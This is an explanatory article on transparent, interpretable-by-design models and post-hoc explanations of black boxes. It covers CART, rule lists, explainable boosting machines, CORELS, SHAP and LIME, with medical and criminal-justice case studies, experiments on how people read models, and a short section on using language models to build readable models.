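# Interpretable-by-design models and language models as an alternative to explaining black boxes

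## Transparent models, black boxes and explanations after the fact

A predictive model uses records of past cases to turn the facts of a new case into a prediction. Hospitals use such models to decide who needs a test, and courts use them to estimate who will be arrested again. A transparent model, also called "interpretable by design" or "glass-box", is short enough for a person to read in full and work through by hand. A black box is a model whose calculation is too large or complex to follow, even for someone who has the code and every number in it. People who use a black box and want reasons usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, an account of the prediction that a separate method produces after training. The alternative is to make the prediction with a transparent model instead.

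### One scan, decided two ways

Suppose a child reaches the emergency department after a car crash with a blow to the belly. A computed tomography (CT) scan will show whether an organ is damaged, but its radiation slightly raises the child's risk of cancer, so doctors do not want to scan everyone. Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance*, looked for the signs that most dependably pick out children whose injuries need treatment. They found three, which make a rule of four lines:

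1. If the abdominal wall shows an injury, such as the mark of a seat belt, scan.
2. Otherwise, if the Glasgow Coma Scale score (a measure of alertness from 3 to 15) is below 14, scan.
3. Otherwise, if the abdomen is tender, scan.
4. Otherwise, do not scan.

A doctor can memorise this and also dispute it. It is an illustration here, and nobody should use it in medical practice. The three signs identified 60 of the 62 children who needed treatment in a separate set of 2,188 patients. They identified 186 of 201 in the larger set from which they were derived, collected by the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) in the United States. Kornblith and colleagues considered that too few.

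An ensemble, which combines the outputs of many smaller models, can make the same decision. *Risk assessment for intra-abdominal injury following blunt trauma in children* (2020) tried six algorithms on the PECARN records, with 19 inputs including vomiting, heart rate and age. One of them, a random forest, placed 73% of the children in a low-risk group with a predicted injury rate of 0.54%. The resulting web application gives each child a personal risk between 0.28% and 39.0%.

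That is more than the four lines offer, but the doctor sees only a number, not how the model reached it. Explaining the number takes a second method. *Construction and validation of a machine learning based prognostic prediction model*, which concerns children with brain injuries, includes a typical example of the result, a "waterfall" chart for a single patient. The chart starts at a baseline prediction and shows how much each input raises or lowers it to arrive at the model's output. For the two children shown, the coma score was among the inputs with the largest effect.

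### Trees, rules and sums

A decision tree is a branching chart of yes-or-no tests, called splits, such as "coma score below 14". Each end point, or leaf, holds a prediction. A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user tries in order, stopping at the first one that fits. A rule set has no order, and a case counts as positive if any rule fits. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a rule list is a one-sided tree, and that you can rewrite a tree as a list by giving each leaf its own rule.

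The belly rule works equally well as an ordered list or an unordered set, because every sign in it leads to a scan. Order matters when the lines lead to different actions. *Comparison of Cervical Spine Injury Clinical Prediction Rules for Children* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) tested a PECARN rule for neck injuries in which the most serious signs lead to a CT scan, a second group leads to an X-ray, and a child with none of these signs needs no imaging. An unresponsive child with a serious head injury fits both groups and gets the CT because that line comes first.

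Other transparent models add things up. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and sums the results, so one more year of age always changes the total by the same amount. An additive model (GAM) relaxes this and gives each input a function of its own:

$$g(\hat{y}) = \beta + \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $x_1$ to $x_p$ are the inputs, $\beta$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve that a reader can plot and inspect separately. The function $g$ converts between the sum and the scale of the prediction, such as a probability. If every curve is a straight line, the model is again linear. The explainable boosting machine, which appears in many of the hospital studies, is an additive model that learns its curves from small trees.

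### How CART grows a tree

The classic algorithm for fitting a tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It starts with all the cases in one group, tries every available split, and keeps the one that leaves the two new groups least mixed. The measure of mixture is impurity. In the form that Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums*, give, CART maximises the impurity decrease

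$$\hat\Delta = \sum_{i \in t} (y_i - \bar{y}_t)^2 - \sum_{i \in t_L} (y_i - \bar{y}_{t_L})^2 - \sum_{i \in t_R} (y_i - \bar{y}_{t_R})^2$$

where $t$ is the group before the split, $t_L$ and $t_R$ are the two groups after it, $y_i$ is the outcome of case $i$, and each $\bar{y}$ is a group's average outcome. If outcomes are simply 1 (injured) or 0 (not), a group of $n$ cases with a share $p$ injured has impurity $np(1-p)$. The Gini impurity that most software uses for yes-or-no outcomes is twice this figure, so it picks the same split.

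In an invented example, four of ten children are injured. The starting impurity is 10 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and there are three signs to choose from.

| Split | Injured, sign present | Injured, sign absent | Impurity left | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt mark | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 0 + 0.86 | 1.54 |
| Tender abdomen | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1.20 + 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Vomiting | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.20 + 1.20 | 0 |

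CART splits on the seat belt mark. The three children who have it were all injured, so their group is pure and needs no further split. The other seven, one of whom was injured, have an impurity of 0.86. If three of them, including the injured child, have a tender abdomen, splitting on tenderness lowers the impurity by 0.19, to 0.67. If four of the seven vomited, again including the injured child, splitting on vomiting would lower it only to 0.75, so CART chooses tenderness. If it stops there, the tree has three leaves, with predicted risks of 100%, 33% and 0%.

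CART is greedy: it picks the best split available at each step and never revises earlier ones. This can make the tree less accurate and larger than necessary. On a standard test problem that Rudin and colleagues reproduce, CART grew a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69% of new cases correctly, while an algorithm that searched for the best whole tree needed only 9 leaves and classified 73% correctly. But this search takes a lot of computation. In 2021, such methods could handle thousands of cases and some tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes, and larger problems remained difficult.

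### Forests, boosting and the limits of reading

A random forest fits many trees independently, each to a different random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. Boosting fits trees in sequence, so that each new tree corrects the errors its predecessors left behind. Both usually predict better than a single CART tree, and both are hard to read for the plain reason that there is so much of them. The forest in *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, has 720 trees, each up to 35 levels deep. Checking one patient's prediction by hand could take 25,200 tests. Nor would reading a few of the trees help much. A single tree in a forest is one voice in an average, and a late tree in a boosted model predicts only what is left over from the others. (FIGS, the algorithm of Tan and colleagues, also adds trees together, but stops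 at a handful of splits in total.)

A model's transparency depends more on its size than on its family. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton's test is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the model and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies this test by capping the depth of its trees. A weaker property, decomposability, requires only that each part of the model make sense by itself. An additive model with forty curves is decomposable, but few people could compute its output in their heads.

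*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the word in a second, later sense: the degree to which an explanation helps a person or a language model predict a model's outputs on new inputs. Under either definition, the evidence is whether a reader can work out the output, regardless of whether they feel they have understood.

### Explaining a black box afterwards

Post-hoc explanations take two main forms, feature attributions and surrogates. A feature attribution divides a single prediction among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*), is based on a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. Suppose a black box gives an average risk of 2%. Knowing only that the abdomen is tender raises the risk to 6%, knowing only that the coma score is low raises it to 4%, and knowing both raises it to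 20%. If tenderness is revealed first, it gets 4 percentage points and the coma score gets 14. If the coma score is revealed first, it gets 2 and tenderness gets 16. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so tenderness gets 10 points and the coma score gets 8. Adding these to the 2% baseline gives the predicted risk of 20%.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution satisfies three conditions: the inputs' shares add up to the prediction, a missing input's share is zero, and an input's share never falls when its contribution grows. The proof assumes a fixed method for computing the prediction when some inputs are unknown. Several methods exist, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the choice affects the shares.

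A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs. It can be global, covering every case, or local, covering only cases close to a particular one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds local surrogates. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of a case, runs them through the black box, gives the closest copies the most weight, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients also serve as an attribution, so surrogates and attributions overlap.

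Explanations after the fact can be very useful for finding problems that a model's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that it relied on irrelevant words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host".

However, an explanation describes the model, and different models of the same patients can produce different explanations. *A deep neural network framework to derive interpretable decision rules* (Zou, Mi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same importance test to four kinds of black box, each trained on data from 1,429 children under two with head injuries, using 24 inputs. The test found nine significant inputs for the neural network, four for a support vector machine, two for boosted trees and one for the random forest.

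### Explaining the black box or replacing it

People build surrogates for two purposes, which are often confused. One is to explain a black box that stays in use. The black box still decides whether the child gets a scan, and the surrogate is used to explain that decision. Where the two models disagree, the explanation is wrong about the decision the child received.

The other purpose is to replace the hospital's black box with the small model, which then makes the decision itself. Disagreeing with the old model is then not in itself a fault, since the small model may be right about the child. A transparent model fitted directly to patient records, without a black box, also makes the decision itself. It needs no separate explanation because, as Lundberg and Lee put it, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning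 Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued more combatively that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary.

Fidelity is the measure of imitation. For yes-or-no outputs, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines it as the share of cases in which surrogate and original agree:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\left(y_{\text{pred},i} = y_{\text{surrogate},i}\right)$$

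where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they differ. The comparison is with the black box, as *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) stresses, and the true outcomes do not enter into it. Suppose a black box is right about 90 children in 100 and a surrogate agrees with it on 95. The surrogate could be right about as few as 85 of them or as many as 95, depending on where the five disagreements fall. High fidelity is what an explanation needs. A replacement has to do well against the outcomes.

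### Measuring a decision against the outcomes

Accuracy is a poor measure when the condition to be detected is rare. Of the 22,430 children in the neck-injury study by Lee and colleagues, 433 had an injury, so a rule that cleared everyone would have been 98% accurate while missing every injury. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of true cases that a rule catches, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. The PECARN neck rule caught 404 injured children and missed 29, a sensitivity of 93.3%. It cleared 13,176 uninjured children and raised 8,821 false alarms, a specificity of 59.9%.

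Many models produce a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which to act. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance over all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.77 for the neck rule.

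That average treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which few doctors would accept. In one comparison of abdominal rules, Kornblith and colleagues gave sensitivity five times the weight of specificity. AUC also depends on who is in the sample. Rudin and colleagues describe a fertility-treatment model whose AUC was inflated because the test cases included many obvious ones.

### Where language models come in

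A language model is a large neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions and write computer code. The text a user gives it is called the prompt. The model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers called an embedding, and phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Language models are black boxes by any of the standards above. For example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers.

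Language models can still help with transparent models in four ways. First, a language model can be used only during fitting. In *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022), CART picks a phrase to split on, such as "not good" in film reviews, and GPT-3 is prompted for a hundred similar phrases. The algorithm discards any that make the split worse. The fitted model then makes predictions by checking a text for the remaining phrases, without using a language model.

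A language model can also supply features. It might read a doctor's notes and answer whether the child vomited, and a short, readable formula would then combine such answers. Because the language model takes part in every prediction, the transparent formula still depends on inputs from a black box.

A language model can read a finished transparent model in written form and try to work out its outputs, or point out a curve that looks medically wrong. It can also write the rule or program itself. A person can then read and test that rule or program line by line without knowing how the language model produced it.

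## Additive models in hospitals and the case against explaining black boxes (2012–2021)

The case for transparent models in medicine owes much to neural networks that were never used on patients. In the mid-1990s, a research project across several institutions set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Home treatment costs less and is safer for low-risk patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues described what went wrong and analyzed the data again with a model that people could read.

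Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. But the project also tested a method that learned rules, and one rule predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other patients.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people

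Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model's inputs included asthma but not the extra care, so the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death correctly summarized the data. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' death rate.

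The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but nobody could locate it because a network spreads the effect of asthma over many weights. They knew of several fixes, such as retraining without the asthma patients or removing asthma as an input. They still did not use the networks on patients, because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could set to zero or make positive.

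A developer could have switched the asthma input on and off and watched a network's prediction change. Modern post-hoc methods more or less automate that test. Rudin grants that even an explanation would have exposed a similar flaw in a chest x-ray network, which had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The asthma case is therefore stronger evidence against using a network without inspecting it than against today's explanations, although an explanation does not fix the flaw it exposes.

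### Fitting one curve at a time

For their second attempt, Caruana and colleagues used an additive model with a few pairwise terms:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j) \in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death. The last sum is what distinguishes this from a plain additive model: $P$ is a short list of pairs of inputs that get a joint term. Statisticians have fitted additive models since the 1980s, usually with smooth curves. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke began building the curves from small trees in 2012 and added the pairs a year later. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released a fast version as the explainable boosting machine (EBM). For a yes-or-no outcome, the fitting goes roughly like this:

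1. Give every patient the same starting score, which corresponds to the overall death rate.
2. Work out each patient's error, the outcome minus the predicted probability. If the prediction is 11%, a patient who died has an error of 0.89 and a survivor has an error of −0.11.
3. Fit a small tree to these errors that may split on age and nothing else. Add a small fraction of its output, say one hundredth, to the patients' scores.
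4. Recompute the errors and do the same for the next input. After the last input, return to age, and keep going round for up to several thousand rounds.
5. For each input, add up all its trees. Every age tree looked only at age, so their sum is a single curve for age, which the software stores as a lookup table.

The tiny steps matter because inputs are correlated. Older patients, for example, tend to have more diseases. If the first age tree took its full step, the model would attribute to age all the risk that the two inputs share, and a different order of inputs would give different curves. With a learning rate of 0.01, training cycles through the inputs so many times that their order hardly matters.

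The algorithm then repeats the whole fit on many random samples of the patients and averages the curves, a procedure called bagging. Caruana and colleagues used 100 samples. Averaging reduces the effect of quirks in any one sample, and the spread of the fitted curves provides error bars.

The algorithm adds pairs of inputs last, ranking every possible pair by how much a joint term would reduce the remaining errors. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs and so 1,035 possible pairs, of which the final model kept ten, including one for age and cancer. Risk rose with age in patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest in the youngest. A reader can view a two-input term as a heat map, but this becomes impractical with three or more inputs.

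All this makes training slow. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reports about 240 seconds per fit on a standard income dataset with the default settings. A tuned version took 26 seconds and reached the same AUC of 0.929. Prediction is fast because it only requires looking up and adding numbers.

### Reading one prediction

The curves are in log odds, so each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts a total score $s$ to a probability. The example patient is 86 and has a temperature above 41.5 °C, and the other inputs add zero to the score. The curve values come from the pneumonia model, and the baseline assumes a death rate of 10%, close to the actual rate.

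| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
| Total | −0.85 |

The model's entire calculation for the patient is a sum, and a total of −0.85 corresponds to a 30% risk of death. Without the fever, the risk would be 14%. For a patient under 50, whose age contributes −0.27, the same fever raises the risk from 8% to 19%. The fever adds one point to the total in both cases, but the probability changes by different amounts.

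Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change their average score. This makes the model easy to edit.

### The asthma term, twenty years later

The second attempt used 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Caruana and colleagues fitted the models to 9,847 of them and tested on the other 4,352. They also tried a much larger problem, predicting who would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, with 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 inputs. The AUCs were:

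| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model matched or beat the opaque models on both problems. On these pneumonia data, the old neural networks had led logistic regression by only about 0.02, and the additive model closed most of that gap. Caruana and colleagues did not report a result for the dataset on which the networks had led by 0.09, so it is unknown whether a transparent model could have closed the larger gap.

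The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph showing lower risk for patients with asthma. It can be repaired by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The data include too few asthma patients who received ordinary care to estimate the size of that increase, so a doctor has to supply the number. Editing the fitted term is different from removing asthma from the data and retraining the model, because a related input such as wheezing could then absorb part of the pattern.

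The other graphs revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. An odd shape in the heart-rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. Risk also jumped at age 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, or just chance in the data. Caruana and colleagues warned against interpreting the curves as causal effects.

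The readmission model is a harder test of transparency because it had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest contributions to the prediction for each of three patients. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, mainly because of 19 hospital stays in the previous year. Each list gives the exact contributions of the terms it includes, but no doctor will have read the whole model. An EBM keeps at least one term for every input, useful or not. Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, reweighted the terms of a fitted EBM with a method that sets many weights to exactly zero. This reduced a model of how fast a nerve disease progresses from 379 terms to 19, with little change in its error on new patients.

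### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a general case against explaining black boxes in a 2019 paper. The argument starts with surrogates, models that approximate a black box in order to explain it. A surrogate that always agreed with the black box could replace it. A surrogate that agrees in 90% of cases misdescribes one decision in ten, and the people affected cannot tell whether theirs was misdescribed. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

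The second half of that conclusion is hasty. A wrong explanation isn't evidence that the prediction is wrong, and anyone with the outcomes can check the predictions directly. The dilemma also applies better to surrogates for a whole model than to attributions for single cases. SHAP's shares for one patient add up exactly to the black box's output, but they can't replace the model because they don't give a prediction for any other patient.

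Even if a model reproduces a black box's outputs, it may rely on different variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal record correlate with race in these data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. The linear model may therefore use race to compensate for nonlinear effects it cannot represent. Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

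COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. The score also needs more than 130 answers. If staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each answer, independently of the others, about 73% of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin argues that black boxes usually aren't much more accurate than interpretable models on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful inputs such as age or blood pressure, so their accuracy rarely justifies these drawbacks. While predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin and colleagues found at most a 1% difference in performance between algorithms. They gained far more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and starting again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants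 to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect this. With limited data, many different models are almost equally accurate. Rudin calls them the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, though this isn't guaranteed for a particular dataset, and the simple model may be hard to find.

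Only the first half of the dilemma is a matter of logic. It takes measurement to find out how often an explanation disagrees with its black box and how large the accuracy gap is. Researchers have since measured the gap many times in medicine and lending. The argument also depends on people making better use of a model they can read, which researchers began to test in experiments with readers in 2018.

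### A rule list with a certificate

Part of Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes from an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists). Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a group that included Rudin, applied it to ProPublica's records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would face a new charge within two years. One of the resulting lists reads:

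1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Where CART is greedy, CORELS finds the list with the lowest value of

$$R = \text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

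and proves that no other list does better. With $\lambda = 0.005$, an extra rule must correct at least half a percent of the cases, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in each training set. The search had about 122 candidate conditions to choose from, which allow almost 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and more than 200 million of four.

CORELS avoids checking most of these because later rules cannot change a person's prediction once a rule has applied to them, so the errors of an unfinished list are permanent. Suppose the best complete list so far has $R = 0.35$, and a two-rule beginning has already misclassified 34% of everyone in the data. Its errors and its two rules add up to 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, so no continuation can beat the current best, and CORELS discards them all. It also keeps only the best order of any given set of rules. When no lists remain to check, the current best is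 optimal. On the Broward County data, the search took less than a minute.

The certificate covers only accuracy on the training data, and only among lists built from those conditions. A tree or an additive model might still do better.

In tests on people left out of the fitting, the CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well within the variation between test groups. Random forests, boosted trees and six other methods did no better. The comparison with those methods matters more for Rudin's argument than the one with COMPAS, which experts designed by hand and which is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS might be readable if it were published. Predicting "no" for everybody would be right 54% of the time, so 66.5% is not impressive. The inputs may contain too little information for any model to do well.

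Transparency did not make the predictions fair. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges for Black defendants more often than for white defendants, even though the CORELS list does not use race. On average, Black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records than white defendants, with 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6. Because the CORELS list is short, anyone can see where the difference comes from and argue about whether age and past offences should count.

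### Replies on behalf of the black box

If an opaque model detects more cancers than any readable one, a hospital that insists on a readable model will miss cancers it could have found. Medicine has never required doctors to understand how a treatment works before using it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials proved the theory wrong. On this view, trust should come from testing a model on the exact decision it will be used for, and a readable model may even lead people to mistake its correlations for causes.

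In the asthma case, the model was right about who dies under standard care, and the mistake was using it to decide who should receive that care. The model still needed to be inspected, because accuracy on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem. The asthma patients among them had gone to intensive care as well. A trial that acted on the predictions might have revealed it, but at the risk of harming patients. Reading the model's rule about asthma revealed it without that risk.

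Other defences of black boxes are narrower. One is that they are reasonable when errors do little harm, as in targeted advertising, and Rudin, who writes about high-stakes decisions, accepts this. Another is that they can prompt new research. A network trained on photographs of the retina could tell men from women, and researchers then looked for the cause of a difference between men's and women's retinas that no one had noticed before.

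Images are a harder case for Rudin's argument, because a short list of rules about pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, and reports that they are about as accurate as ordinary networks. The comparisons are part of the calculation, but the network that computes which parts look alike is still far too large for a person to follow.

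Some critics accept Rudin's criticism of explanations but don't want to give up black boxes. Boris Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, note that the opaque function still makes the decision even after it is explained, "because it is typically the most accurate one." Rudin denies that black boxes are typically more accurate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends such explanations, arguing that even approximate ones can help doctors understand a system, justify their decisions and work more accurately with it. A 2025 review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

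Rudin's two policy proposals also depend on how transparent models compare with black boxes in accuracy. The stronger proposal would forbid using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same problem.

### Two libraries

Even the weaker proposal requires that people can fit transparent models fairly easily. This was difficult in the 2010s because the code for each method was often hard to find and worked in its own way. Two free Python libraries addressed this.

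Microsoft released InterpretML in 2019 with the first implementation of the EBM. It also includes linear models, rule lists and other transparent models, along with post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, so a user can inspect a readable model and an explained black box in the same display. Singh, Nasseri and colleagues (2021) released *imodels* from the University of California, Berkeley. It concentrates on rules, and covers rule sets, rule lists, trees such as CART, and short formulas with whole-number weights. Much of it adapts other researchers' code. Singh, Nasseri and Yu (2022) also list optimal rule lists and FIGS, which adds together a few small trees. In their example, FIGS predicts diabetes from eight risk factors with an AUC of 0.820.

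Both libraries follow the conventions of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. `fit` trains a model, `predict` applies it to new cases, and in imodels `print` writes out the rules. An analyst who already has a random forest can try a rule list by changing a line or two of code. This makes a transparent model an easy baseline to add, and a hospital can ask a vendor why it hasn't provided one.

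Comparing methods at their default settings can be misleading. Nori and colleagues did this with the EBM and four other methods on five datasets. On credit-card fraud, the EBM scored 0.975 and LightGBM, a popular boosting program, scored 0.685. XGBoost, a similar program, reached 0.981 on the same data, so LightGBM's low score probably reflects poor settings more than a limit of boosted trees. On heart disease, with only 303 patients, the EBM scored 0.916 and logistic regression 0.895. In 2025, Liyanage and Thayasivam ran the EBM on a heart-disease dataset, again with default settings, and it scored 0.887.

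Later versions of InterpretML also made editing routine. Greenwell and colleagues describe two commands added in version 0.4.4, one that multiplies a term by a chosen number and another that removes terms that no longer contribute. With these commands, a user can delete the asthma term in two lines of code.

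## Experiments with people who read transparent models (2018–2026)

If being able to read a model helps people use it, they should be better at predicting what it will do, following its advice when it is right, and overruling it when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested all three claims in four experiments with 3,800 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Being able to read the model helped people predict what it would do, but only when the model was very small. The experiments did not support the other two claims.

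### Pricing apartments

Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and almost exactly the same predictions. Some people had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used all eight facts. About half of each group saw the model's weights, and the rest saw just its prediction.

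The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, they worked through twelve more. For each one, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions most accurately, while those who could see all the weights of the eight-input model guessed least accurately, behind even people who saw no weights.

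People who saw the model's two weights followed its predictions about as closely as people with the eight-input black box did. Departing from the predictions made their estimates less accurate. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model alone.

The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a mistake. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra ones raised its prediction by $700,000. People who saw the model's weights were well placed to object, yet they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't. The effect was small, and judging by the test statistics, showing the weights accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's answers. The advantage in guessing the two-input model's output accounted for about 13%.

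A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they had seen any model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the mistake about as well as the others. In the fourth, with 800 people, the gap returned but disappeared when a message on the screen pointed out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers drew attention away from the apartment itself. If so, designers can easily address the problem by asking users for their own judgment first and warning them about unusual cases.

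The researchers had invented the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the model's weights that it would overprice extra bathrooms. Transparency therefore helped the people who studied the model beforehand to find the mistake, but it did not help those who applied it case by case. The asthma problem in the pneumonia model was found in the same way.

### What slows a reader down

Size matters for other models too. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 people work out models' outputs by hand, and accuracy fell as the number of operations grew. (Researchers have since given language models similar tests.)

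Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which features of a rule set slowed people down most. They invented aliens with food preferences and illnesses, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and wrote rules that matched each alien's situation to foods or medicines. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, to check one, or to judge whether it would still be right if one fact changed. The table gives the time that each change to the rules added to a correct answer.

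| Change to the rules | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more repetition of each input | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

The effect of repetition could be due to chance. A newly defined concept is a combination of inputs that is named on a separate line, so that the other rules can use the name. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time, although Lage and colleagues had expected the names to help. If this carries over to medicine, a rule that uses the term "severe crash" and defines it elsewhere will take longer to apply than one that includes the definition.

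In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to make a recommendation, and they got more of them wrong. A defendant who asks what would have lowered a risk score is asking this kind of question.

None of the changes to the rules reliably affected accuracy. But the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, and the analysis covers only 367 of the 900 recruits, mainly because many of the others failed the practice questions.

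Even experts may misread the heat maps that show pairwise terms in additive models such as EBMs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes replacing these heat maps with ordinary curves that each apply under a stated condition. In a test with 25 people, the 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert answered 65.4% of the questions correctly with the new curves and 30.8% with a pairwise model. The sample is very small and the method's developers ran the test, but 30.8% is still a poor score for experts reading a model meant to be transparent.

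### Planted errors in an income model

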